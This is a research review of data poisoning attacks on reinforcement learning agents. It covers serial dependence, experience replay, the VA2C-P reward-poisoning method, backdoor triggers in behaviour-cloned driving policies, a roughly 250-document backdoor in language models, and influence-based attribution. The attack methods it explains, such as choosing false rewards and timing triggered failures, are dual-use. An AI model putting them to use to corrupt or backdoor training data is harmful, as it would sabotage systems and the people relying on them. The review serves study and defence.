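# Correlated training data and the poisoning of reinforcement learning

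## What poisoning assumes about data, and how reinforcement learning data differ

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers developed most of the theory of poisoning for supervised learning, where a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that the vast majority of the literature dealt with supervised image classifiers. An RL agent's experience arrives as a sequence in which each record depends on the one before, and Sun and colleagues argued in 2020 that this undermines the usual assumptions about poisoning. Whether it does,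 and whether that helps the attacker or the defender, depends on the assumption.

### What the attacker of a classifier takes for granted

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, model poisoning as a game. The defender has n clean examples from one fixed distribution. The attacker, who knows these examples and the defence, adds εn more. The defender trains on everything, usually after discarding outliers, and the defender's loss is the model's error on fresh examples. This loss varies a lot with the task. Adding 3% poisoned reviews to a film-review dataset raised a classifier's test error from 12% to 23%. But when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the defender knew the true centre of each class, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison.

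This attacker relies on a fixed dataset. The clean examples exist before the attack, and nothing the attacker adds changes them. The examples are also independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. This makes them exchangeable, so their order carries no information. The defender relies on the i.i.d. assumption as much as the attacker does. Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee substitutes error on the training set for error on fresh examples, and the standard arguments for that step require many independent draws.

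The attacker can also estimate the effect of each example separately. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, built an early attack on exactly this ability to predict how a malicious point shifts a classifier. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave a general formula. If a training example z counts slightly more, the loss on a test example changes at the rate

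−∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the gradients ∇L measure how the loss on each example responds to the model's parameters, and H is the curvature of the average loss over the whole training set. No retraining is necessary to compute it. They used the formula to doctor photographs for a classifier that tells dogs from fish. By changing one of 1,800 training images, too slightly for the eye to notice, they flipped the verdict on 57% of the 591 test images that the classifier had got right. With ten altered images they flipped all but one. (They attacked each test image separately, with its own doctored training set.)

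Finally, the attacker's budget is counted in examples, and researchers usually state it as a poisoning rate, the share of the data that the attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share can be the wrong measure. They planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, or 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model. They also varied how often poisoned batches appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. This made little difference, although attacks using very dense batches needed more poisoned samples in total. So even without RL, training examples are only approximately exchangeable for a model that learns batch by batch.

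### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning, with one small machine

As an example, suppose a workshop machine is either sound or worn, and each hour the agent chooses to run it or repair it. Running a sound machine earns a reward of 1 and wears it out with probability 0.05. Running a worn machine earns 0.1 and leaves it worn. Repairing the machine earns nothing and restores it with probability 0.05.

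This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, a reward function, and a starting state or a distribution over starting states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "run when sound, repair when worn". A transition is one record of experience (state, action, reward, next state), and a trajectory is the ordered sequence of transitions from one run of a policy.

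The agent's objective includes later rewards as well as this hour's. The return from time t is r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the expected return from it under a given policy. Under the repair policy, the sound state has value 7.63 and the worn state 2.37. These values depend on each other, since the value of a state is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the worn state, this gives 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 7.63 + 0.95 × 2.37) = 2.37. Running the worn machine for one hour before going back to repairs has an expected return of 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.37 = 2.23, so repair is the better choice even though its immediate reward is lower.

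Reinforcement learning methods differ in which policy's data they can use. An on-policy method learns from data that the current policy has just collected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular on-policy method, works in rounds. The agent runs its policy to fill a buffer with transitions, updates the policy on that buffer, and starts again with the new policy (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Snapshot of Influence*). An off-policy method can learn about one policy from data that another collected. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, is off-policy.

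Online agents keep collecting data while they learn. The term "offline RL" has sometimes been used more loosely, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reserves it for learning from a fixed dataset with no further collection, and this report uses it in that sense.

### Three departures from i.i.d. data

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) calls poisoning particularly dangerous in RL because training relies on sequential interaction. This explanation combines three properties that have different consequences. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) lists them separately as obstacles to training a neural network on video games: rewards can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned them, successive states are highly correlated, and the distribution of the data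 changes as the agent learns new behaviour.

The correlation is serial dependence between records. If the machine is worn at noon, it is probably still worn at one o'clock, so the learner gets less information from those two records than it would from two independent ones.

Delayed consequences affect what the learner computes from the records. Suppose an attacker raises every recorded reward for running a worn machine from 0.1 to 0.3. Running it then looks worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.37 = 2.43, which is more than repair. A learner that plans from these records will never repair, and will value the worn state at 3.0. It will also raise its estimate for the sound state from 7.63 to 7.83, even though the attacker changed no records of a sound machine. The effect of the false reward spreads backwards along the chain of states, shrinking by a factor of γ at each step.

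Feedback is the dependence of future data on the policy learned from past data. An online agent misled by the false rewards stops repairing the machine, which wears out and stays worn, so every later record shows a worn machine running. Feedback then helps the defender if the attacker has stopped interfering, because the new records show the true reward of 0.1 and the agent can discover its mistake. Feedback would help the attacker if the false rewards had instead made repair look less rewarding than it is. The agent would stop repairing and never collect the records that would correct its error, unless it sometimes tried actions at random.

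Feedback also makes the effect of a single record ambiguous. It can mean how removing the record would change what the agent learns if all the other records stayed the same, or if the agent then went on to collect different data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that these two effects differ when a learner influences the data it collects, but not when its data are static.

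Not all three departures apply to every kind of learner. The table includes behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions.

| Setting | Serial dependence | Delayed consequence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes, within each recording | No | No |
| Offline RL | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online RL | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Offline RL, like supervised learning, trains on a fixed dataset, and Ma and colleagues poisoned such datasets as early as 2019. A budget that counts poisoned examples is harder to apply to RL, because an attacker may alter a few transitions heavily or all of them a little. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, note that the size of an attack is usually measured by its largest single change when the agent plans in an already poisoned environment. They argue that the total change over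 time is more relevant for an agent that learns as it goes.

Adjacent transitions also share a state. The next state in one record is the starting state in the following one, so an attacker who changes "worn" to "sound" at the end of the noon record contradicts the start of the one o'clock record. Rows of a supervised dataset don't constrain each other like this. To avoid the contradiction, an attacker must edit both records, or leave the states alone and falsify rewards, which belong to one record each. Image data can require more edits. The game-playing agent of Mnih and colleagues saw the last four screens stacked as one state, so an attacker who doctored one screen would have to make the same change in five consecutive transitions. This overlap helps only a defender who compares neighbouring records, which a learner that draws transitions singly from a shuffled store never does.

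### How much a correlated trajectory is worth

Mixing time measures serial dependence as the number of steps after which the probabilities of a chain's states barely depend on where it started. Under the repair policy, the machine changes state with probability 0.05 each hour, in either direction, so in the long run it is sound half the time. The probability that it is in its original state after t hours is ½ + ½ × 0.9ᵗ.

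Maity and Mitra (2025) use a common definition of mixing time in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*. It is the first t at which the distribution of states, from any start, is within ¼ of the long-run distribution in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For the machine it is ½ × 0.9ᵗ, which is 0.27 after six hours and 0.24 after seven, so the mixing time is seven hours.

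The effective sample size of N correlated steps is then roughly N divided by the mixing time. With a mixing time of seven hours, a log of 1,000 hours is equivalent to about 143 independent observations. This rule is accurate only up to a constant factor. For an estimate of the share of hours in which the machine is sound, the exact variance is 19 times what independent hours would give, so the log is equivalent to about 53 independent observations. If the machine changed state ten times more slowly, the mixing time would be 69 hours and, by the same variance calculation, the log would be equivalent to fewer than six.

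Suppose an attacker relabels 50 of the 1,000 hours from worn to sound. The recorded share of sound hours rises by 0.05 whether or not the hours are correlated, but correlation increases the noise around that share. With independent hours the standard error is 0.016, so a defender who knows that the share should be one half sees a deviation of about three standard errors. With the machine's correlated hours the standard error is 0.069, so the same deviation is less than one standard error and looks like ordinary variation.

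But the defender can also look at the order of the hours. A single false "sound" hour in the middle of a worn spell implies two changes of state in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 400, so 50 scattered ones would be easy to spot. The attacker can avoid this by putting all 50 in one block, since about one sound spell in twelve lasts that long anyway. Serial dependence therefore weakens defences based on averages, strengthens those based on order, and gives the attacker a reason to make contiguous edits rather than scattered ones. The standard methods of robust statistics rely on averages and, as Maity and Mitra observe, assume that the clean data are i.i.d.

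### What experience replay repairs

Since 2013, experience replay has been the usual remedy for correlated data in off-policy deep RL. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits the method to work by Lin in 1992. The agent stores its transitions in a memory and trains on random draws from it instead of on the latest step. Mnih and colleagues kept the last million frames and drew 32 transitions at a time. Two random draws from a memory that large are usually far apart in time, so a batch looks much more like one from supervised learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect this way.

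Replay does not restore the assumptions of supervised poisoning. Shuffling the machine's 1,000 hours of data spreads the redundancy evenly over the batches, but the data still contain only as much information as 53 independent observations.

Delayed consequences remain in full. For each transition drawn, the network trains towards a target equal to the recorded reward plus γ times its own current estimate of the best value in the next state. A false reward therefore affects the targets of other transitions, whatever order they are drawn in. These targets also change as the network learns, whereas a classifier's labels stay fixed.

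Replay weakens the feedback between a policy and its training data but doesn't remove it. *Learning to Play* (2026), another textbook, lists preventing unwanted feedback loops among the benefits of replay. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, samples from the left-hand side dominate training while moving left looks best, and samples from the right dominate once the preference switches. A long memory reduces these swings by averaging over many past policies, but the policy still determines what enters the memory. Replay also keeps poisoned records in use for a long time. If the agent draws one batch of 32 per step from a memory of a million transitions, it draws each transition about 32 times before overwriting it. Clean records are reused just as often, so the poisoning rate doesn't change. Prioritized replay draws the more informative transitions more often, so it could raise that rate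 if poisoned records look informative.

### Behaviour cloning, where the old assumptions hold

A cloned policy learns from recorded states, each paired with the action an expert took there, much as a classifier learns from labeled images. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a conference tutorial, describes how an attacker can poison both. The attacker can make a classifier adopt a chosen rule f† by setting every label to f†(x), and can make a cloned policy adopt a chosen policy π† by setting every recorded action to π†(s). The tutorial adds that most RL agents do not learn this way. A Q-learner trained on the falsified log learns from the rewards that followed the recorded actions instead of copying the actions.

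Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, used a standard backdoor attack from image classification, with no theory of trajectories, against a policy that drove a simulated racing car. They put a red patch of 3×3 pixels into 5% of the frames in which the expert accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames, and did not change the recorded actions. When the patch appeared, it nearly always made the cloned policy accelerate. Without the patch, the policy drove about as well as one trained on clean data, with a mean reward of 839 against 841.

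Sequence mattered again once the car was driving, because one wrong acceleration in a bend leads to situations that no demonstration covers, where further errors follow. Kalra and colleagues limited the patch to 100 appearances. Showing it at random moments lowered the mean reward from 833 to 795. Showing it only when the policy was almost certain of some other action lowered the mean reward to −4,732 (standard error 1,179). With the same timing, a patch of grey noise, which gave them weaker control over the policy, lowered the reward only from 858 to 577.

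## The original argument and its first experiment

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, aimed to poison agents that learn online. They say earlier attackers either assumed perfect knowledge of the environment or borrowed their methods from supervised learning, and they name three challenges that those attackers avoided. First, the attacker cannot see future data, because each poisoned update changes the policy that will collect them. Second, samples are not i.i.d., because what the agent does in one state affects the states that follow. Third, the attacker usually doesn't know the dynamics of the environment, so they cannot calculate what the agent will encounter.

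The argument about correlation depends on the claim about i.i.d. samples, which Sun and colleagues also call the "data-correlation problem". This problem concerns the dependence between steps within one training iteration, which is one round of collecting trajectories and updating the policy. Sun and colleagues treat the unavailability of future data as a separate problem, which arises from feedback and concerns the dependence between iterations. Unknown dynamics are a gap in the attacker's knowledge and do not concern dependence between samples.

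### An attack that backfires

Sun and colleagues illustrate the data-correlation problem with a small task in which the attacker wants to lower the agent's total reward. At one state the agent has two actions, and the attacker sees that one earns less right away and lures the agent into choosing it. But this action leads to a state with a much higher reward several steps later.

Suppose a steady action pays 1 at every step from then on, and a delayed action pays nothing until a single reward of 100 nine steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steady action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the delayed action is worth 0.9⁹ × 100 = 38.7. An attacker who compares only immediate rewards would mistake the delayed action for the worse one and push the agent towards it, nearly quadrupling the agent's return. The agent might never have found the reward of 100 otherwise. An attacker who compares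 returns would instead cut the recorded reward of 100 to below 25.8, so that the delayed action looks worse than the steady one. This attack requires one false reward per trajectory, nine steps after the choice it is meant to change.

The example is a fair warning to attackers, but it demonstrates delayed consequences rather than serial dependence. If the learner instead receives each transition as an independent draw from a simulator that can start in any state, the serial dependence disappears. The delayed action is still worth 38.7, and the short-sighted attacker still picks the wrong action. The opposite case is a task in which actions affect only the immediate reward, while states persist for long spells, like the weather. Successive records are then strongly correlated, yet an attacker who compares immediate rewards is always right.

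### Actions as labels

The criticism mainly targets an attack that Behzadan and Munir (2017) describe in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. They attacked a deep Q-network, a neural network that applies Q-learning to the screens of a video game. According to Sun and colleagues, the attack treats the network's actions much like a classifier's labels and ignores how the current action affects later ones.

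The attacker in this scheme can alter pixels but not the score. Before the attack, they train an agent to lose the game by rewarding it with the negative of the score. During the attack, they train a replica of the victim's network on everything the victim sees. At each step they find the action the losing agent would take in the next state, compute a small change to the pixels that makes the replica rate this action highest, and show the victim the altered screen. The replica can stand in for the victim's network because such changes transfer between networks. When Behzadan and Munir trained a second network on the same experience, more than 70% of the changes computed for the first one also affected the second.

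The experiment tested the full attack on the game Pong. The attacked agent's reward soon fell below that of an agent that wasn't attacked, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. But the attacker was altering screens the whole time, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from what the network had learned and how much came from the immediate effect of an altered screen.

Sun and colleagues are right about how this attack computes each image. Behzadan and Munir themselves compare the step to forcing a classifier into a chosen wrong class. They mention correlation only as a flaw of older Q-networks, and write that experience replay restores the i.i.d. setting, which it cannot fully do. Sun and colleagues' criticism of the choice of "labels" is less fair, because the losing agent learned by RL and takes long-run reward into account. In the task with the steady and the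 delayed action, an agent with negated rewards would value the steady action at −10 and the delayed one at −38.7. It would choose the steady action, and the attack would push the victim in the harmful direction. The 2017 attack therefore avoids the mistake that the example illustrates, but it does not estimate how a misled victim will change the data it collects next.

### A sequence that the learner cannot influence

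Some of the difficulty comes from having to attack one step at a time. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) studied this difficulty without correlated data in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*. In their setting, training items arrive in sequence, and the attacker can alter each item only as it arrives, without knowing the later ones. But the items are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the learner's actions don't affect them, so past items are representative of future ones.

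This lets the attacker plan. Zhang and colleagues let ε be the total absolute difference between the true distribution and the attacker's estimate of it. They prove that planning with the estimate instead of the true distribution raises the attacker's cost by at most γC_max ε/(1 − γ)², where C_max is the largest cost of a single step. When the items come from a finite dataset, this excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items seen.

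In one test, the items came from two overlapping clusters centred at −1 and +1, and the victim was an algorithm that estimates the two centres. The attacker wanted to move the estimates to −3 and +3, and was penalised at each step for both the distance of the estimates from these targets and the size of the change made to the item.

| Attacker | Total discounted cost over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
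| Greedy: minimises the cost of the current step only | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead from past items | 1,265 |
| Knows every future item | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker made changes too small to move the estimates far. The planning attacker made large changes early and later needed only small ones to hold the estimates in place. On ten more data streams, drawn from real datasets, the greedy attack again did little better than no attack.

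A short-sighted attack can therefore fail even on i.i.d. data, because each item has a lasting effect on the learner's parameters. In online RL, the attacker also no longer has a fair sample, because the learner's actions affect the data it receives later.

### The full problem and its greedy relaxation

Sun and colleagues formulate online poisoning as an optimisation problem. Training runs for K iterations. In iteration k the old policy π_{k−1} collects the observations O_k, and the learner's update rule f turns them into a new policy, π_k = f(π_{k−1}, O_k). Write η(π) for the expected total reward of a policy. An attacker who falsifies rewards, and wants the agent to do as badly as possible, would choose the false rewards for all remaining iterations so as to minimise

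η(π_k) + η(π_{k+1}) + … + η(π_K)

under two limits. They may poison at most C of the K iterations, and within a poisoned iteration the root-mean-square change to the rewards may not exceed ε. The poisoning rate C/K is thus a share of training iterations, and the attacker may alter every transition in an iteration they poison.

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. To judge a set of false rewards, the attacker has to work out which policy the learner would derive from them. Someone poisoning a classifier's fixed dataset does this for one round of training, but here the attacker has to do it for every remaining iteration, and each resulting policy determines the data for the next. Even if the attacker knows the environment perfectly and can compute all the future observations, the problem is NP-hard when C is much smaller than K, so no known method solves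 large cases efficiently. An attacker without that knowledge could train a model of the environment in advance and use it to predict the observations, but Sun and colleagues warn that this could take a great deal of computation.

Their own method, Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P), keeps only η(π_k) and drops the rest of the sum. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm, its current policy and its observations, but has no access to the environment and cannot try out π_k there. Instead they estimate its performance from the trajectories that the old policy has just collected, by averaging

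[π_k(a|s) / π_{k−1}(a|s)] × [G − V(s)]

over the recorded steps. The ratio gives more weight to the actions that the new policy would take more often. G is the return from that step on, computed from the true rewards. V is the critic, a network that the attacker trains on the victim's trajectories to predict G from the state. The difference G − V(s) estimates the advantage of an action, or how much better it turned out than usual in that state. Subtracting V makes the estimate less noisy.

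The attacker then searches for the false rewards by trial. They change one reward slightly, simulate the learner's update, and record how the estimate changes. After doing this for every reward in the batch, they move all the rewards in the direction that lowers the estimate, bring the total change back within ε, and repeat the process.

VA2C-P would not make the mistake in the example because it uses G. Once the data contain a trajectory that reached the 100, the delayed action shows a return of 38.7, and the attacker steers the agent away from it. RL algorithms handle delayed consequences in the same way, so the attacker needs no new technique. VA2C-P does not handle feedback, because when it drops the later policies from the sum, it also drops every effect of the present poison on future data.

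It is hard to tell how much damage an attacker gives up by using the greedy solution. Sun and colleagues prove that this solution always satisfies the constraints of the full problem. They also derive a condition it must meet to be optimal, assuming a deterministic environment and smooth updates. With two iterations left, the change in the current false rewards that most harms the next policy must point in the same direction as the change that most harms the policy after it. An attacker can check this only after the later observations have arrived. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the two clusters, the greedy attacker achieved only about 11% of the saving possible with full foresight. But that attacker was penalized for every change and so held back, whereas an attacker using VA2C-P has a fixed limit on changes in each poisoned iteration and no reason to stay below it.

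### The stability radius and the timing of attacks

With only C iterations to poison, the attacker wants those in which a given change to the rewards moves the policy furthest. Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest poison that changes the resulting policy by more than δ:

φ_δ = inf { ε : some poison of size at most ε gives max_s d(π′(·|s), π̌′(·|s)) > δ }

Here π′ is the policy after a clean update, π̌′ is the policy after a poisoned one, and d is a distance between the action probabilities they assign in state s. An update with a small radius is vulnerable.

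A poison smaller than the radius can do only limited harm. If d is total variation distance, it lowers the expected return by at most

4δ²γA_max/(1 − γ)² + 2δ Σ_s g(s) max_a |A(s,a)|

where A is the advantage under the clean policy, A_max is its largest absolute value, and g(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s. With γ = 0.99, the value in all their experiments, and δ = 0.01, the bound is at most about 6 × A_max. With δ = 0.1 it can reach 416 × A_max, so it is informative only when the policy hardly moves. It also covers a single update, and says nothing about the trajectories that the altered policy will go on to collect.

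Computing the radius would require a search over all possible poisons. VA2C-P instead takes a poison of the permitted size ε and measures how far it would move the policy. The attacker uses the poison only if this distance ranks high enough among those from the iterations so far. If 10 attacks remain for 50 iterations, the distance must be in the top fifth.

This rule selects sensitive updates but ignores how long a bad policy would have to distort later data. These two considerations can conflict. Sun and colleagues found that the distances tend to shrink during training. If they shrank steadily, every new iteration would rank below the earlier ones, and the attacker would save most of the budget until the end, when little later data remained to distort.

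### Tests against random poisoning

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on four policy-gradient algorithms: vanilla policy gradient, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. These algorithms adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The agents learned five tasks from Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart and making simulated robots hop or walk. Each test used ten random seeds, and each training run had about 1,000 updates.

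One baseline was a random attacker, which picks C iterations at random and shifts the rewards in an arbitrary direction by the permitted amount. The other, AC-P, computes its false rewards exactly as VA2C-P does but picks the iterations at random. Both VA2C-P and AC-P lowered the agents' rewards more than the random attacker did, and their damage grew with the share of iterations poisoned. The random attacker's results showed no consistent trend as that share grew. VA2C-P did more damage than AC-P in most cases, so choosing which iterations to poison helped.

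In some tests, random poisoning helped the learner. An agent learning to hop with ACKTR earned three times as much reward with random poisoning as without it. Sun and colleagues regard this as rare in supervised learning, where a randomly changed label is just wrong. In RL, they argue, a reward is not the true value of an action, and a false reward may lead the agent to a rewarding state it would otherwise have missed. They think this reflects the fact that future data is unavailable and samples are not i.i.d.

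A simpler explanation covers at least part of it. If the random changes raise rewards as often as they lower them, they don't change any policy's expected return, whether or not the data are correlated. Similar noise in the numerical targets of a regression, which is supervised learning on i.i.d. data, doesn't change the expected targets either. The comparison with wrong labels therefore shows the difference between categories and noisy numbers more than the difference between i.i.d. data and trajectories. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for an attacker who adds a constant to the reward at random moments. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains equally, so their ranking stays the same. If better policies have longer episodes, a positive constant increases their advantage. For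 example, a hopping robot's episode ends when it falls, so random bonuses would reward it for staying upright.

### Whether the tests isolate correlation

The experiments compare attackers that all faced the same kind of correlated trajectories. No experiment varied the correlation or included a supervised learner. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues conclude that the same budget may do more damage to an RL system than to a supervised one, but that a specific goal is harder to reach in RL. They argue for both claims from the structure of the problem, and their experiments don't test either one.

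Serial dependence happened to vary between the algorithms. Vanilla policy gradient and PPO updated on one unbroken episode at a time, while A2C and ACKTR updated on 16 five-step fragments, one from each of 16 parallel copies of the environment. But the algorithms differ in so many other ways that comparing them shows little about the effect of serial dependence. A controlled test would keep the learner, the rewards and the budget the same and change only the mixing time.

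VA2C-P's success also counts against one of the three challenges. Sun and colleagues argue that the best poison has to anticipate future data, but their attack ignores future data and still does a lot of damage. Lack of access to future data may keep an attacker from finding the optimal attack, but it evidently doesn't prevent a strong one.

Their most direct test of borrowed methods was to try the 2017 attack. They adapted it to policy-gradient agents and strengthened it by giving the attacker the victim's actual parameters instead of a replica. It still did poorly, which they attributed to stochastic policies. Apart from occasional exploration, a Q-network agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a small perturbation that puts the runner-up ahead changes what the agent does. A policy-gradient agent samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same perturbation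 only shifts the probabilities. This difference between the two kinds of learner would exist even if every transition were an independent draw.

A further trial used SAC, an off-policy algorithm with experience replay. The attacker could attack every iteration and alter each batch after the learner had drawn it. VA2C-P again lowered the reward substantially, so shuffling the transitions did not protect the learner. Without a matching run on unshuffled data, the trial cannot show whether shuffling made the attack easier or harder.

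Later attacks matched or outdid VA2C-P with less information or less computation. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an attack that needs no knowledge of the learner's algorithm roughly matched VA2C-P on a simulated swimming task with PPO. Xu and colleagues had earlier used Sun and colleagues' code on the same task to compare a fixed rule with a version of VA2C-P that is given the learner's algorithm but not its parameters. The rule lowers the reward whenever the agent's action is close to the one that an arbitrary, preselected policy would take. It uses only the current state and action, and never estimates a return. The agent averaged 30.07 per episode without an attack, 25.49 under VA2C-P and 14.75 under the fixed rule. The rule took 136 seconds of computation, compared with 7,050 for VA2C-P.

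## Proofs and measurements of what one training record does

An attacker who can change only a few records needs to know which ones to change, and a defender who suspects poisoning needs to know which records caused the damage. For a classifier, both can estimate how the trained model would differ if one example were different. This is harder in online RL, because changing one record would also change the data the agent collects afterwards. The proofs and measurements of how much this matters for online agents come from work on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training records. That work involves no attacker, so applying it to poisoning is an inference.

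### Influence functions on a fixed dataset

The formula that Koh and Liang used to doctor photographs is an influence function, a tool from robust statistics. When an example z is given slightly more weight in training, the model's parameters move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z), where H is again the curvature of the average loss. Removing z from n training examples takes away a weight of 1/n, so the parameters move by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Replacing z with a poisoned version shifts that weight from the original to the poisoned version, so the parameters move by about the difference between two such terms. An example has a large influence if the model fits it badly and few other examples constrain the parameters in the direction of its gradient.

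The derivation assumes that training has minimised the average loss and that this loss is smooth and strictly convex. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted effects closely matched those of actual retraining. Deep networks violate these assumptions. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) says that influence functions speed up solving the bilevel attack problem but capture the role of training data poorly in modern networks. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that even state-of-the-art versions, applied directly, fail to identify the poisoned examples in such networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, show that even with a convex loss, the estimates tend to understate the effect of removing data when a model has about as many parameters as examples. They also describe simple poisoning attacks that escape detectors for this reason.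 Inaccurate influence scores for an RL agent therefore do not necessarily indicate feedback.

In offline RL, the agent's actions don't affect its training data, so attackers can use influence functions much as they would on a classifier. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a transition's influence grows with its temporal-difference error, the gap between the network's value estimate and its training target. They divide a fixed total perturbation across the dataset in proportion to this error. In one test on a simulated walking robot, the trained agent scored 3,718 with clean data, 929 when each attacked transition had the same limit, and 681 with the proportional method. In another setting, the equal limit did slightly more damage. Their derivation treats the training target as a constant, although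 the target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so it doesn't account for how a false reward spreads to earlier states.

*IF-CPS* (2026) also uses influence functions to find poisoned examples in recorded demonstrations, adapting the functions to controllers whose outputs affect their later inputs. A defender allowed to discard 30% of the demonstrations caught all 20 poisoned ones for a simulated quadrotor but only 12 of 20 for a lunar lander, compared with about six expected from discarding at random.

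### Replay and intervention

A training record's effect can be defined with the later data either held fixed or collected again. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Amit Kiran Rege defines both effects precisely and proves how they differ.

Training runs for T rounds. In each round the learner collects a record and updates its parameters, with a weight that is normally 1. If the weight is 0, the learner collects the record but learns nothing from it. F measures the result of training, such as the expected reward of the final policy. Suppose the weight in round t changes to 1 + ε. Replay (unrelated to experience replay) trains the changed learner on the later records exactly as they occurred, while intervention keeps the records up to round t and lets the changed learner collect the rest.

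The influence of a record is the rate at which F changes with ε. Rege proves that

influence under intervention = expected influence under replay + Σ_c Q̇(c) F(c)

where c runs over all possible sequences of later records, Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes with ε, and F(c) is the result of normal training on c. The first term covers what a changed learner would make of the same data. The sum is the future-data correction, which covers the change in the data themselves. It is large when the changed learner is more likely to meet sequences that lead to a distinctly better or worse result. It is zero when the probabilities don't change, or when every sequence leads to the same result.

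The correction also disappears whenever the later data don't depend on the learner's parameters, however they depend on earlier data. A learner watching the weather gets strongly correlated records but cannot influence them, so replay and intervention agree on average. The same is true of a learner trained on a fixed log of trajectories.

### What the later data can reveal

Replay takes far fewer resources than intervention because it needs no new data. However, Rege proves that replay cannot in general substitute for intervention, no matter how much is done. The proof assumes that the analyst has more information than any real log contains, namely the probability of every later sequence in normal training and the result of replaying each one at every value of ε.

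The counterexample has two rounds. After the first, the learner's only parameter equals ε, the change in the first record's weight, which is 0 in normal training. The second round produces the final result, which is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kε)) and 0 otherwise, where k is a property of the environment. In normal training, the result is a fair coin flip whatever k is. Replay keeps that result fixed, so changing the weight has no effect on it. All the information from replay is therefore the same for every k, but the influence under intervention is k/4. Removing the first record lowers the probability of a 1 from 50% to 2% if k is 4, and raises it to 98% if k is −4.

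In this example the environment responds directly to the learner's parameter, in a way the analyst doesn't know. Ordinary RL environments respond only to actions. The workshop machine wears out depending on whether the agent runs it or repairs it, whatever the numbers in the agent's network. In such cases the probability of a later sequence under the changed learner is its original probability multiplied by

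π_changed(a | x) / π_original(a | x)

for each action a that the learner takes in a situation x. An analyst who knows the learner's update rule and its action probabilities can calculate these ratios. Reweighting the original data by them then gives the exact effect of intervention, provided that the original learner had some chance of producing every sequence that the changed one could produce. The analyst must also be able to work out F for the policies that result.

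In principle, this recovers the correction given the full distribution of training runs, but a defender usually has only one run. The product of the ratios can also become very large or very small. If the changed policy were 5% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that sequence would get a weight of about 131. Rege does not test how well the reweighting works with realistic amounts of data.

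Rege proves that the correction is also unrecoverable if rewards depend on the learner's parameters in an unknown way. An attacker can create this dependence by reading the learner's current policy before choosing the false rewards, as in the attack by Sun and colleagues. The defender doesn't know the attacker's rule for choosing rewards, so this adaptive poisoning is harder to trace from a log than a fixed false reward.

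### A record whose influence changes sign

Replay can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Rege proves this for a two-armed bandit, a task in which the learner repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and receives a reward of 0 or 1. Let p be its probability of choosing arm 1. After a choice it updates the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), by

+ηwR/p if it chose arm 1, or −ηwR/(1 − p) if it chose arm 0

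where η is the learning rate, w the weight of the record and R the reward. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm compensates for the fact that the learner tries unlikely arms less often.

The explanation in the paper's main text doesn't fit this rule. It describes a learner that chooses the worse arm, receives no reward, and therefore shifts towards the better arm. But when R = 0, the policy doesn't change. The proof in the appendix uses a different case, in which the first record is a success with the better arm.

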